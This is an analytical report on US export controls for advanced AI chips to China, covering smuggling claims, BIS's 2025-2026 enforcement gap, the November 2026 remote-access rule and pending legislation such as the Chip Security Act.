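The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a nonpartisan research institute in Washington that works on national security and foreign policy, argues in four texts published between May 2025 and July 2026 that Chinese firms keep getting around the chip controls and that the government should tighten them. Jack Burnham, a senior research analyst in the FDD's China programme, writes of the "pervasiveness" of smuggling and of schemes that "repeatedly target" a loophole, but none of the four texts uses the stronger word "routine". *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, a Tom's Hardware summary of the CBS News investigation of Aivres and RiCloud, does describe chips as "routinely sold to companies in the U.S." before they go to Southeast Asia by lease or shipment.

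### What the FDD claims, and on what evidence

The earliest text is the FDD's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a public comment to BIS dated 15 May 2025. The FDD asked for improvements to the worldwide licensing framework, which exporters were to start complying with that day, but BIS had scrapped it two days earlier, as Kharon reported. The FDD accuses China of circumventing the controls through "a combination of licit and illicit means". It also attributes servers containing "hundreds of thousands of advanced chips" to smuggling networks in neighbouring countries.

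Burnham's FDD brief *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) appeared on 20 March, the day after the Super Micro indictment became public, and deals most directly with purchases inside the United States. Burnham correctly notes that, under the law, "Chinese firms operating in the United States can freely purchase advanced U.S. chips". He argues that this encourages smuggling, because prosecutors can charge only the illegal export, not the use of the chips. He wants Congress to limit Chinese firms' access to American AI chips "regardless of their location", strengthen due diligence laws and give BIS more resources.

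His evidence is the Super Micro, Janford Realtor and Operation Gatekeeper prosecutions. They support his claim about smuggling but are poor examples of the loophole because, as far as prosecutors have disclosed, none of the buyers had a Chinese parent company. His call for stronger due diligence therefore fits these cases better than his proposed limits on Chinese firms do.

Burnham gives no figures for the number of Chinese-owned buyers in the United States, their purchases or the chips they obtained, and the other three FDD texts do not discuss the US route. The FDD has therefore identified this form of circumvention but has not measured it.

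Burnham's next brief, *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), published by FDD on 2 June, concerns Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside both China and the United States. He writes that American firms may have sold "an untold number of high-end chips" over more than a year, that they had "illicitly sold" them, and that the scale is "likely significant". He cites a surge in purchase orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are, and a New York Times report that the Chinese military had sought Nvidia chips before and after the controls began. Neither shows how much the subsidiaries bought, because American cloud companies also order chips for Southeast Asia and a Chinese military unit can buy chips within China without using a foreign subsidiary.

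FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (16 July 2026) is mainly about licensed H200s. Two days earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told a congressional hearing that "a small quantity of chips" had gone to China and Hong Kong. Burnham replies that even small shipments could help the Chinese military. He also writes that the government had "allowed" the overseas subsidiaries to buy without a licence, though in June he had called the same sales illicit. Both descriptions have some basis, because it is unclear what BIS suspended in May 2025.

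### The gap from May 2025 to May 2026

The headquarters rule that BIS introduced in November 2023 controlled who received chips. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the worldwide framework, which controlled where chips went. Because exporters then needed a licence for nearly every country, BIS did not need a separate rule for Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

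Then, in May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements, but it did not explain what happened to the older requirement it had just moved into the framework. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how this left the trade unsure whether the older control had lapsed too.

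The rule for a weaker class of chips had stayed in place. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that exporters were asking whether BIS now enforced the headquarters rule only for that class. If so, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could have bought Blackwells without a licence but would have needed one for less powerful chips. BIS probably did not intend this, which supports its later claim that the older requirement had never stopped applying.

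On Sunday, 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance addressing a question from exporters, whether it still enforced the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS replied, "The answer is yes." According to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), an unsigned paper dated the previous Friday had been circulating in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing such chips.

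BIS let "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using, storing, disposing of and servicing chips that had already arrived "until further notice". Without this exemption, a Malaysian technician who repaired a server might have broken General Prohibition Ten. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operators", and advises data centres to recheck their obligations when they add capacity or take on new clients.

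### Why the same sale can be lawful or unlawful

Suppose that in September 2025 a Californian server maker shipped Blackwell servers, without a licence, to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company. If BIS's announcement had suspended both requirements, BIS would not punish the server maker. The sale would be lawful circumvention, at least in practice, though BIS had not yet repealed the text of the requirements.

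Under BIS's reading, the same sale is a violation. A spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). On this view there was no loophole, and anyone who shipped controlled chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence was smuggling, even if they believed BIS had dropped the rule.

The change of provision may also have made the rule stricter. The 2023 version applied only if the exporter knew that the chips were destined for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Hogan Lovells points out that the provision BIS now cites imposes strict liability, so an exporter could be liable even if it didn't know its customer had a Chinese parent. Baker McKenzie treats the May 2025 announcement as a return to the 2023 control, which would bring back the knowledge test. The guidance names the newer provision,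 which better fits Hogan Lovells's reading.

A third, stricter reading is that the worldwide framework remains legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury drew this conclusion from a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found on 12 May 2026 that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). Baker McKenzie regards this finding as a procedural irregularity that does not change the position of companies following the earlier rules.

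The table applies the three readings to sales of Blackwell servers in September 2025:

| Reading of the May 2025 announcement | Sale in California to a Chinese-owned US company | Export to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | Export to an unrelated Malaysian company |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS suspended both requirements | No licence | No licence in practice | No licence in practice |
| BIS suspended only the worldwide requirement (BIS's view) | No licence | Licence | No licence in practice |
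| BIS did not validly suspend either (Pillsbury's view) | No licence | Licence | Licence, with exceptions |

The dispute does not affect the Californian sale, so confusion about overseas subsidiaries cannot explain purchases through companies such as RiCloud. The May 2026 guidance did not restrict those purchases.

### "Hundreds of thousands" of chips

Reuters reported that nobody was sure how many chips had left during the year. It gave one estimate, hundreds of thousands, from a chip industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain. Other outlets repeated the figure, but it comes from one unnamed person. It does not distinguish a Blackwell from an older chip with a fraction of its power, and Reuters does not explain how the source separated sales to Chinese subsidiaries from other exports to the region.

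Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations supported the FDD's general claim but not its figure. He wrote in a post quoted by Reuters that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale". This was an expert's inference, and he did not identify any purchases.

The figure would be large, of the same order as Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled into China in 2025. The FDD's "hundreds of thousands" is a separate claim, since it concerns smuggling and dates from two days after BIS announced the non-enforcement. It would be a mistake to add the two or treat one as confirming the other.

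Some evidence also points against large-scale purchases by subsidiaries. That same year, ByteDance arranged to use Aolani's Blackwells, and Tencent reportedly used Datasection's. Companies would have had less reason to rent if they believed they could buy Blackwells freely through their own subsidiaries, although renting also spares them the cost of buying the hardware.

### Nvidia's position on diversion

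Nvidia's denials have narrowed. The FDD's March brief quotes the company dismissing smuggling allegations as "tall tales" and claiming that there was no evidence of diversion. NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) reports that in a closed session with lawmakers on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang maintained only that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them to China. Two days later he told a Senate hearing that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

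The narrower denial could be true even if the FDD is right about how much smuggling there is. Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor or cloud company, and the diversion may happen several sales later. Nvidia's legal exposure for sales inside the United States also depends on what it knew.

Gregory Allen, the founder of the analysis firm Decision Tree Research and a former Defense Department official, doubts that Nvidia tried hard enough to find out whether its chips were being diverted. He told NPR that in 2025 the company's export control executives assured him that they took compliance seriously, but admitted that they had not read news reports describing how smugglers could get around its safeguards. He called Nvidia's efforts "embarrassing". If his account is accurate, the company's statement that it had seen no evidence of diversion was weak evidence at the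 time that none was happening. But not reading the news does not prove that anyone deliberately avoided the facts, which BIS would need to show to treat ignorance as knowledge.

Nvidia's other argument, that China's military already has enough domestic chips, appears again in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026). It concerns the consequences of diversion, not whether it happens. Allen disagrees, saying that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China and that some are at military AI research organisations.

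On the gap of 2025 and 2026, Tolomia reports that an Nvidia official told Reuters the guidance did not affect the company, because Commerce had already informed it of the licence requirement by letter. Nvidia could therefore hardly claim confusion about its own exports. The letter also supports BIS's statement that it had not dropped the requirement. But only Nvidia had received the letter, so a server maker that exported Nvidia's chips in its own products might still have had to work out the rule from a press release.

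### Is it frequent?

A practice can be routine in the sense that it happens often, and the best evidence of this for US intermediaries comes from Aivres's shipments. Speedmatrix received 200-odd shipments in about a year, mostly from Aivres, or three or four a week. That is frequent enough to call routine, but whether the shipments were circumvention depends on who used the servers and on the disputed ownership of Speedmatrix's parent, Megaspeed.

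Few such sellers appear in the records. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* cites a CBS News finding of "at least two companies". Of these, only Aivres has a long documented record of exports. Nobody has published a count of Chinese-owned companies in the United States that buy controlled chips, so "routinely" fits Aivres better than it fits Chinese-owned companies as a group.

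*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), the C4ADS study of shipments and university contracts, considers all routes into China together and finds a "sustained and adaptive ability" to acquire restricted chips. Several years of records from different sources support this finding. But university purchases and shipments through Vietnam or India do not show how often the chips first passed through an American company.

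The evidence on overseas subsidiaries is weaker than Burnham implies. Neither he nor Reuters names a Chinese subsidiary that bought Blackwells during the gap, gives the date of a sale or cites a shipping record. Frequent purchases are plausible, given the demand and the legal confusion, but nobody has documented them publicly.

### Is it large in volume?

The dollar value of the equipment moving through US intermediaries is large. Aivres exported more than $3 billion of Nvidia equipment to Southeast Asia alone, though many of the chips may have stayed in the region and some may have served customers who were not Chinese. Prosecutors say smugglers also bought servers from American companies and sent them to China. Those servers are worth less, but the Super Micro case alone includes $510 million of them.

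The figure for chips that went to overseas subsidiaries depends on an estimate by Reuters's unnamed source. Import data give it some support. McGuire told ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, and had in effect replaced China as a destination. But those imports also include chips for American cloud companies and for local firms that rent to Chinese clients, so they show that subsidiaries could have bought many chips but don't establish that they did.

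The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China "lawfully procures large volumes of advanced AI chips" and also gets around the controls through the cloud. A large total could therefore involve much less lawbreaking than the word "smuggling" implies.

### Does it go unpunished?

The evidence is strongest for this meaning of "routine", though for different reasons in the two cases. A Chinese-owned company that buys chips in California and uses them there faces no penalty because it breaks no rule. The government has not accused RiCloud of wrongdoing or blacklisted Aivres. Burnham complained about this gap in March.

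Prosecutors have brought at least five cases over smuggling through American companies, and courts have convicted several defendants. Nobody knows how likely smugglers are to be caught, but the risk is too high to call the practice penalty-free.

Penalties for companies abroad have been slow and limited. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after it began investigating the company, and the government has announced no charges. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes McGuire's argument that the listing will do little. A separate rule already gives the US jurisdiction over advanced AI chips made in Taiwan, and the listing means that BIS will by default refuse suppliers a licence to sell them to Megaspeed. The listing therefore does more than McGuire suggests, though it came after Megaspeed had imported billions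 of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

BIS's position on sales to overseas subsidiaries during the gap is harder to explain. It maintains that these sales always required a licence, which would make the unlicensed ones violations, yet it let data centres keep running the chips. The June brief does not cite a penalty for any such sale. BIS did point exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests it expected some to come forward, and Hogan Lovells warns that BIS could still bring cases on a strict liability basis. Prosecuting would be awkward, since any exporter could reply that BIS had taken a year to answer the question.

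Burnham wants the government to go further and revoke access to chips that Chinese firms obtained unlawfully. That would be fairer to exporters who applied for licences and lost business to those who did not. It would also require BIS to find the chips, prove who owned them at the time of export, and defend in court an interpretation of the rules that many exporters had doubted.

### The argument that tighter controls backfire

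*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 10 June 2026) begins with a report of hundreds of cases in which Chinese military entities sought Nvidia chips. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with corporate donors, does not dispute the report, but he disputes the conclusion that the United States should therefore close more loopholes.

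Castro judges the controls by whether they preserve America's lead, not by how many chips they stop. Five years ago, he writes, Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly relied on American technology and wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. When they could no longer count on supplies, they invested in alternatives, and Huawei gained customers, revenue and better chips. American companies lost sales, and developers trained on Chinese platforms stopped contributing to American ones. He accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced firms to use weaker technology, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success".

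Sun (2026) makes a related argument in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*. He contends that tighter controls leave Chinese firms more dependent on scarce resources, which gives them a stronger reason to align with the government's priorities.

Leaky controls do not refute Castro's argument, because it rests on uncertainty about supply. A Chinese company that can get Blackwell chips through a Malaysian provider this year may still buy from Huawei if it expects to lose access next year. The controls might then push Chinese companies toward Huawei, as Castro fears, without denying China much computing power.

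Castro's argument is weakest on what would have happened without the controls. He infers that they caused Huawei's rise because it came after them, but Beijing would still want its own chip industry if the controls ended. Castro himself notes that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington eases restrictions. The 600,000 licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong warehouses in November 2026 fit that pattern. If Beijing turns away chips it is allowed to buy, looser controls may not win back the market Castro wants to recover.

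Burnham makes a similar forecast but reaches the opposite policy conclusion. In his July brief, he argues that Beijing lets leading firms buy H200s to relieve a shortage while it completes the move to domestic chips, so each sale helps China through the transition. Castro thinks continued sales would slow that move by keeping customers on American technology. The prices Chinese buyers pay for smuggled Blackwells suggest that domestic chips are not yet a full substitute. This supports Burnham's argument about the short run, but does not show whether the shortage will lead to better Chinese chips sooner.

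## What the 2026 rules change, and what they leave open inside the United States

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control what foreign data centres do with American chips, as well as where the chips go. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), affects chips obtained through US-based companies in two ways. It requires a licence to send controlled chips to five more countries, and a licence to supply any foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Sales and rentals inside the United States still need no licence.

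The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its remote access rule as an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while the agency takes comments until 19 January 2027. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) with writing the rule. Julian Gewirtz, a former NSC official, told ChinaTalk that he took this unusual credit as a sign to the world that the rule would last. He was still worried, because President Trump was about to meet Chinese leaders who did not want it. The US had already suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce.

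### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send controlled chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chris McGuire presumes Brazil is on the list because companies are setting up large data centres there for ByteDance and others. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

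Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information.

The requirement makes it harder to falsely name Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, the method prosecutors describe in the ALX and Earthmade cases. An exporter who names either country must now apply for a license, so BIS can look at the customer before the servers leave. McGuire expects smugglers to respond by moving to countries such as Bhutan or Nepal. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. The requirement does not affect a buyer like Hao Global, which told Lenovo its first order would stay in the United States.

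Malaysia is also tightening its checks. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Investigators could compare the two figures, as US officials did with Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its sites.

### The threshold for renting to Chinese companies

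The second provision applies in every foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips involved. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, and McGuire at about 800, or roughly 200 of the most advanced Blackwells.

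The threshold applies to computing capacity regardless of how long it is rented, so a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, but one that rents 500 for three years does not. The threshold is still low enough to prevent a company from training a leading model at a single site below it. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 5.4 million H100-days, which would take 750 H100s, just under the threshold, almost 20 years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need 80 such sites.

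Even small contracts can exceed the threshold. If 200 of the newest Blackwells total 12 million TPP, the 256 B300s that Moonshot agreed to rent in August come to about 15 million. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the January 2025 framework would have let exporters send more than twice as much without a licence.

Splitting a contract between buildings does not help an operator stay under the threshold if the buildings count as "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds no clear answer on whether an operator must add together the chips that separate customers rent. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in one building, the operator may be over the threshold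 or well under it.

The words "to or for" extend the control to customers' customers. A Singaporean cloud firm that rents servers in Japan and sublets them to a developer in Hangzhou provides computing power for a Chinese company, so the supplier needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that BIS also applies the control to a non-Chinese customer that uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or merely provides models to one.

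BIS has also made it harder for suppliers to claim they didn't know of a forbidden use. A supplier must find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether it looks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the matter before shipping. According to National Law Review, BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of those checks.

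The control continues after delivery. If a Japanese data centre buys chips for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, and the operator needs a licence even though the servers have not moved.

### Contracts that already exist

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reported that the new requirements would take effect in 90 days, but only this provision has that grace period. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

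BIS does not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks it means the 12 million threshold. On that reading, Datasection would need a licence to keep serving Tencent from Osaka, if Tencent is the customer. Aolani would also need one to serve ByteDance with the planned 36,000 Blackwells, which amount to more than a hundred times the threshold.

Operators that don't obtain a licence "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that wants to buy more Nvidia hardware, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

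BIS will review applications case by case, but an operator that applies for a Chinese customer may be giving the agency evidence of an earlier violation. BIS now says its older headquarters rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

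Nvidia's own 49% limit on Chinese customers keeps operators within the older test but does not ensure that they stay below the new threshold. In a data centre with 20,000 H100s, the limit would allow Chinese tenants 9,800, about 13 times that threshold.

### Recommendation systems and American cloud companies

The main exemption from the data centre control is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on services such as online shops and social networks. The system must be used for nothing else and must not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot on the same servers. A provider's measurements do not reveal what a computing job is for, so BIS will depend largely on what the customer declares.

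A US-headquartered cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence because American recipients are exempt. WilmerHale points out that the data centre control has no such exemption, so the same company needs a licence before it rents more than 12 million TPP of those chips to ByteDance.

### Which steps of the Aivres and RiCloud routes need a licence

The table applies the rule to both companies. For the earlier period, it uses the industry's understanding of the law, which BIS now disputes for some rentals.

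| Step | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres or RiCloud in California | No | No |
| Aivres sells servers to a cloud company in Texas | No | No |
| Aivres ships servers to a non-Chinese cloud company in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Aivres ships servers to a Japanese data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No | Yes |
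| RiCloud ships servers to its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| RiCloud keeps servers in California and rents them to a Chinese company | No | No |

The rule should have a large effect on Aivres, because the $5.6 billion of goods in its trade records went to Southeast Asia. Aivres would now need a licence to supply Aolani because of both the country and the use. It would also need one to supply Megaspeed because of the Entity List.

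RiCloud can keep operating as before if its servers stay in California. The proposed lease to the Taiwanese whisky importer covers 300 servers, or about 2,400 B300 chips, 12 times McGuire's figure for the threshold. RiCloud would need a licence to ship them to Taiwan, which is not one of the five countries, if it knew the computing power was for a Chinese company.

The exemption for American recipients covers companies with a US headquarters *or* a US parent, so a company like RiCloud, run from San Jose with a parent in Shenzhen, might qualify when it sends servers to its own site in Malaysia. It would still need a licence, because the headquarters rule separately requires one for any company with a Chinese parent.

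### Why Chinese rentals could move to Virginia

Like the older controls, the new control applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not reach servers that stay in the United States. This is so even though BIS writes in the background to the rule that the control covers data centres "wherever located", which seems to include those in the United States.

McGuire calls this a "huge loophole". He told ChinaTalk that until the government closes it, Chinese companies will move their computing from Johor in Malaysia to Northern Virginia, which will become "the center of China AI". A provider now needs a licence to rent a Chinese company 10,000 Blackwell chips in Johor, but not in Northern Virginia. Large Chinese companies have been willing to rent in the United States before, as ByteDance reportedly did when it used Oracle's American servers in 2024.

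The forecast may be too strong. Data centre operators in the United States would have to find space and power for the new tenants, and some may turn them down, as two small providers did in 2024. A Chinese company would also risk signing a lease shortly before the US government closes the gap.

A move to Virginia would have some advantages for the United States. American officials can inspect chips there much more easily than chips in Johor, and prosecutors can subpoena the provider's contracts and login records. If the government decided to cut off a customer, the provider would be under the jurisdiction of US courts. But cutting off the customer would not recover models it had already downloaded.

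Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy would follow. Restrictions could give Chinese firms more reason to rent chips in the United States, the one country that the rule does not cover, because more of the world's rentable chips would be there.

McGuire says Commerce already has the authority to close the gap. One way would be a provision like the existing one for spacecraft, which treats some transfers of control inside the United States as exports. WilmerHale, however, doubts whether BIS has the statutory authority for everything it has done abroad. Controls on rentals entirely within the United States would probably face at least as strong a challenge.

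### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, still matters mainly because BIS's authority is in doubt. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate cloud access. A data centre that BIS penalised under the November rule could cite that support in court, along with BIS's old advice on cloud services.

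Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, writes that the bill would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. On this description, Commerce could regulate the rental without finding an export or a transfer, and the bill might cover a server in Virginia. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy triggers fresh US push*, citing the Financial Times, describes the bill as aimed at chips located overseas. If it covers only those chips, it would strengthen the November rule in court but would not reach rentals of servers inside the United States.

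Even the broader version might miss a Chinese-owned company in Texas that buys and runs servers for its own use, because it is not renting access from anyone.

The Remote Access Security Act looks unlikely to pass in 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three measures that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, and the Act is not one of them.

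### The Chip Security Act and location checks

One of the three is the Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

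A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply that quickly to a server in Texas or Kuala Lumpur.

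Such checks would have been useful in nearly all the criminal cases, in which chips allegedly went to China after a false declaration. They would also make it harder to use dummy servers with genuine labels, as in the Super Micro case, because the dummies cannot sign a message. Their usefulness would depend heavily on which chips had to have them. Hao Global bought its first boards as a domestic customer, so a requirement that applied only to declared exports would have missed them. If Nvidia had to build the check into every chip, including those it sold to American buyers, an owner's failure to respond would be a warning sign.

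Location checks cannot detect remote access. A location check would correctly place a RiCloud server in San Jose, no matter who was using it.

The other two measures matter less for the US route. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences for exports to China, but a purchase in California doesn't need a licence. According to Eastland's report, the Match Act concerns Chinese access to chipmaking equipment.

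### Customer identification by American cloud companies

In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to check customers' identities and report foreign customers that trained certain large AI models. It would cover the rentals that the November rule leaves out. For example, a provider in Virginia that rented 10,000 Blackwells to ByteDance would have a verified record of the customer, and the government could ask for it.

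Checking only the account holder's identity would not catch a Chinese group that rented through its Californian subsidiary, because the customer would be a real American company. The provider would also have to look up the customer's parent company and ask about subtenants, since a reseller could pass the servers on. RiCloud, as a provider, would have had to check its customers, but a Chinese-owned company that used its own servers would have had no customers to check. The proposal dealt with identification and reporting, so by itself it would not have stopped a lawful rental.

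The mandatory version evidently did not take effect, because two years later members of Congress were asking for something weaker. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer said it would give American companies the "legal clarity" to report customers who use their infrastructure against the United States. That would help providers worried about breaking confidentiality promises, but those that depend on Chinese customers or have a Chinese owner would have little reason to use it.

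### Blacklisting affiliates and checking owners before a sale

The Affiliates Rule will return on 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends its suspension again. It would bar an unlicensed shipment from California to, say, a Thai company half owned by Inspur. It would not stop Nvidia from selling to Aivres, which is an American company, or affect RiCloud, whose parent is not on the Entity List.

Chip sellers could check their buyers' owners without waiting for BIS. Nvidia would have had little trouble identifying RiCloud's parent, which is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The November rule already makes suppliers ask foreign data centres about Chinese ownership among their customers, and Nvidia could ask American buyers the same questions. But no rule would then forbid the sale, so the check would work only if Nvidia was willing to refuse a lawful customer.

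Ownership checks would also have missed the buyers in the criminal cases because, as far as prosecutors have disclosed, none of those buyers had a Chinese parent company.

### What tighter controls cost

BIS has little time to spare for licensing. Four of the newly controlled countries are among the world's largest importers of AI chips. Every existing data centre that serves large Chinese customers also needs a decision by 17 February. BIS's regulations allow up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect could still be waiting on 17 February.

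BIS also has to check that customers comply with the conditions of approved licences. Its few export control officers will now have to examine customer lists and subleases as well as serial numbers. If BIS falls behind, it will either approve applications with little scrutiny or delay exports to companies that have nothing to do with China. A licence requirement for domestic sales would give BIS many more transactions to review.

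The rules also burden lawful companies. In Malaysia, a Japanese or German cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can import by filing reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that the rule may affect companies that finance data centres as well as those that own them. Operators may have to rewrite contracts so that customers disclose who uses the chips.

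Extending the controls to sales inside the United States would move that burden onto American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, most of which prosecutors have not accused of anything. Lenovo, for example, has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina and sells servers to American customers. A licence requirement for every buyer with a Chinese parent could force it to ask BIS for permission to buy parts for an Ohio hospital's server. Applying the 12 million threshold to domestic sales would be narrower, since it would exempt small purchases and focus on amounts that could train a large model.

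The lost sales are hard to estimate because the rule is new. McGuire expects the rule to affect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Datasection expected almost half of its sales this year to come from a single customer, reportedly Tencent. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October, according to Eastland. But those sales fall under different rules, and Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

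American cloud companies could gain sales under the present rule if Chinese customers move from data centers in Johor to data centers in Virginia. They would lose that business if Washington closed the domestic gap, so they have a commercial reason to oppose that change.
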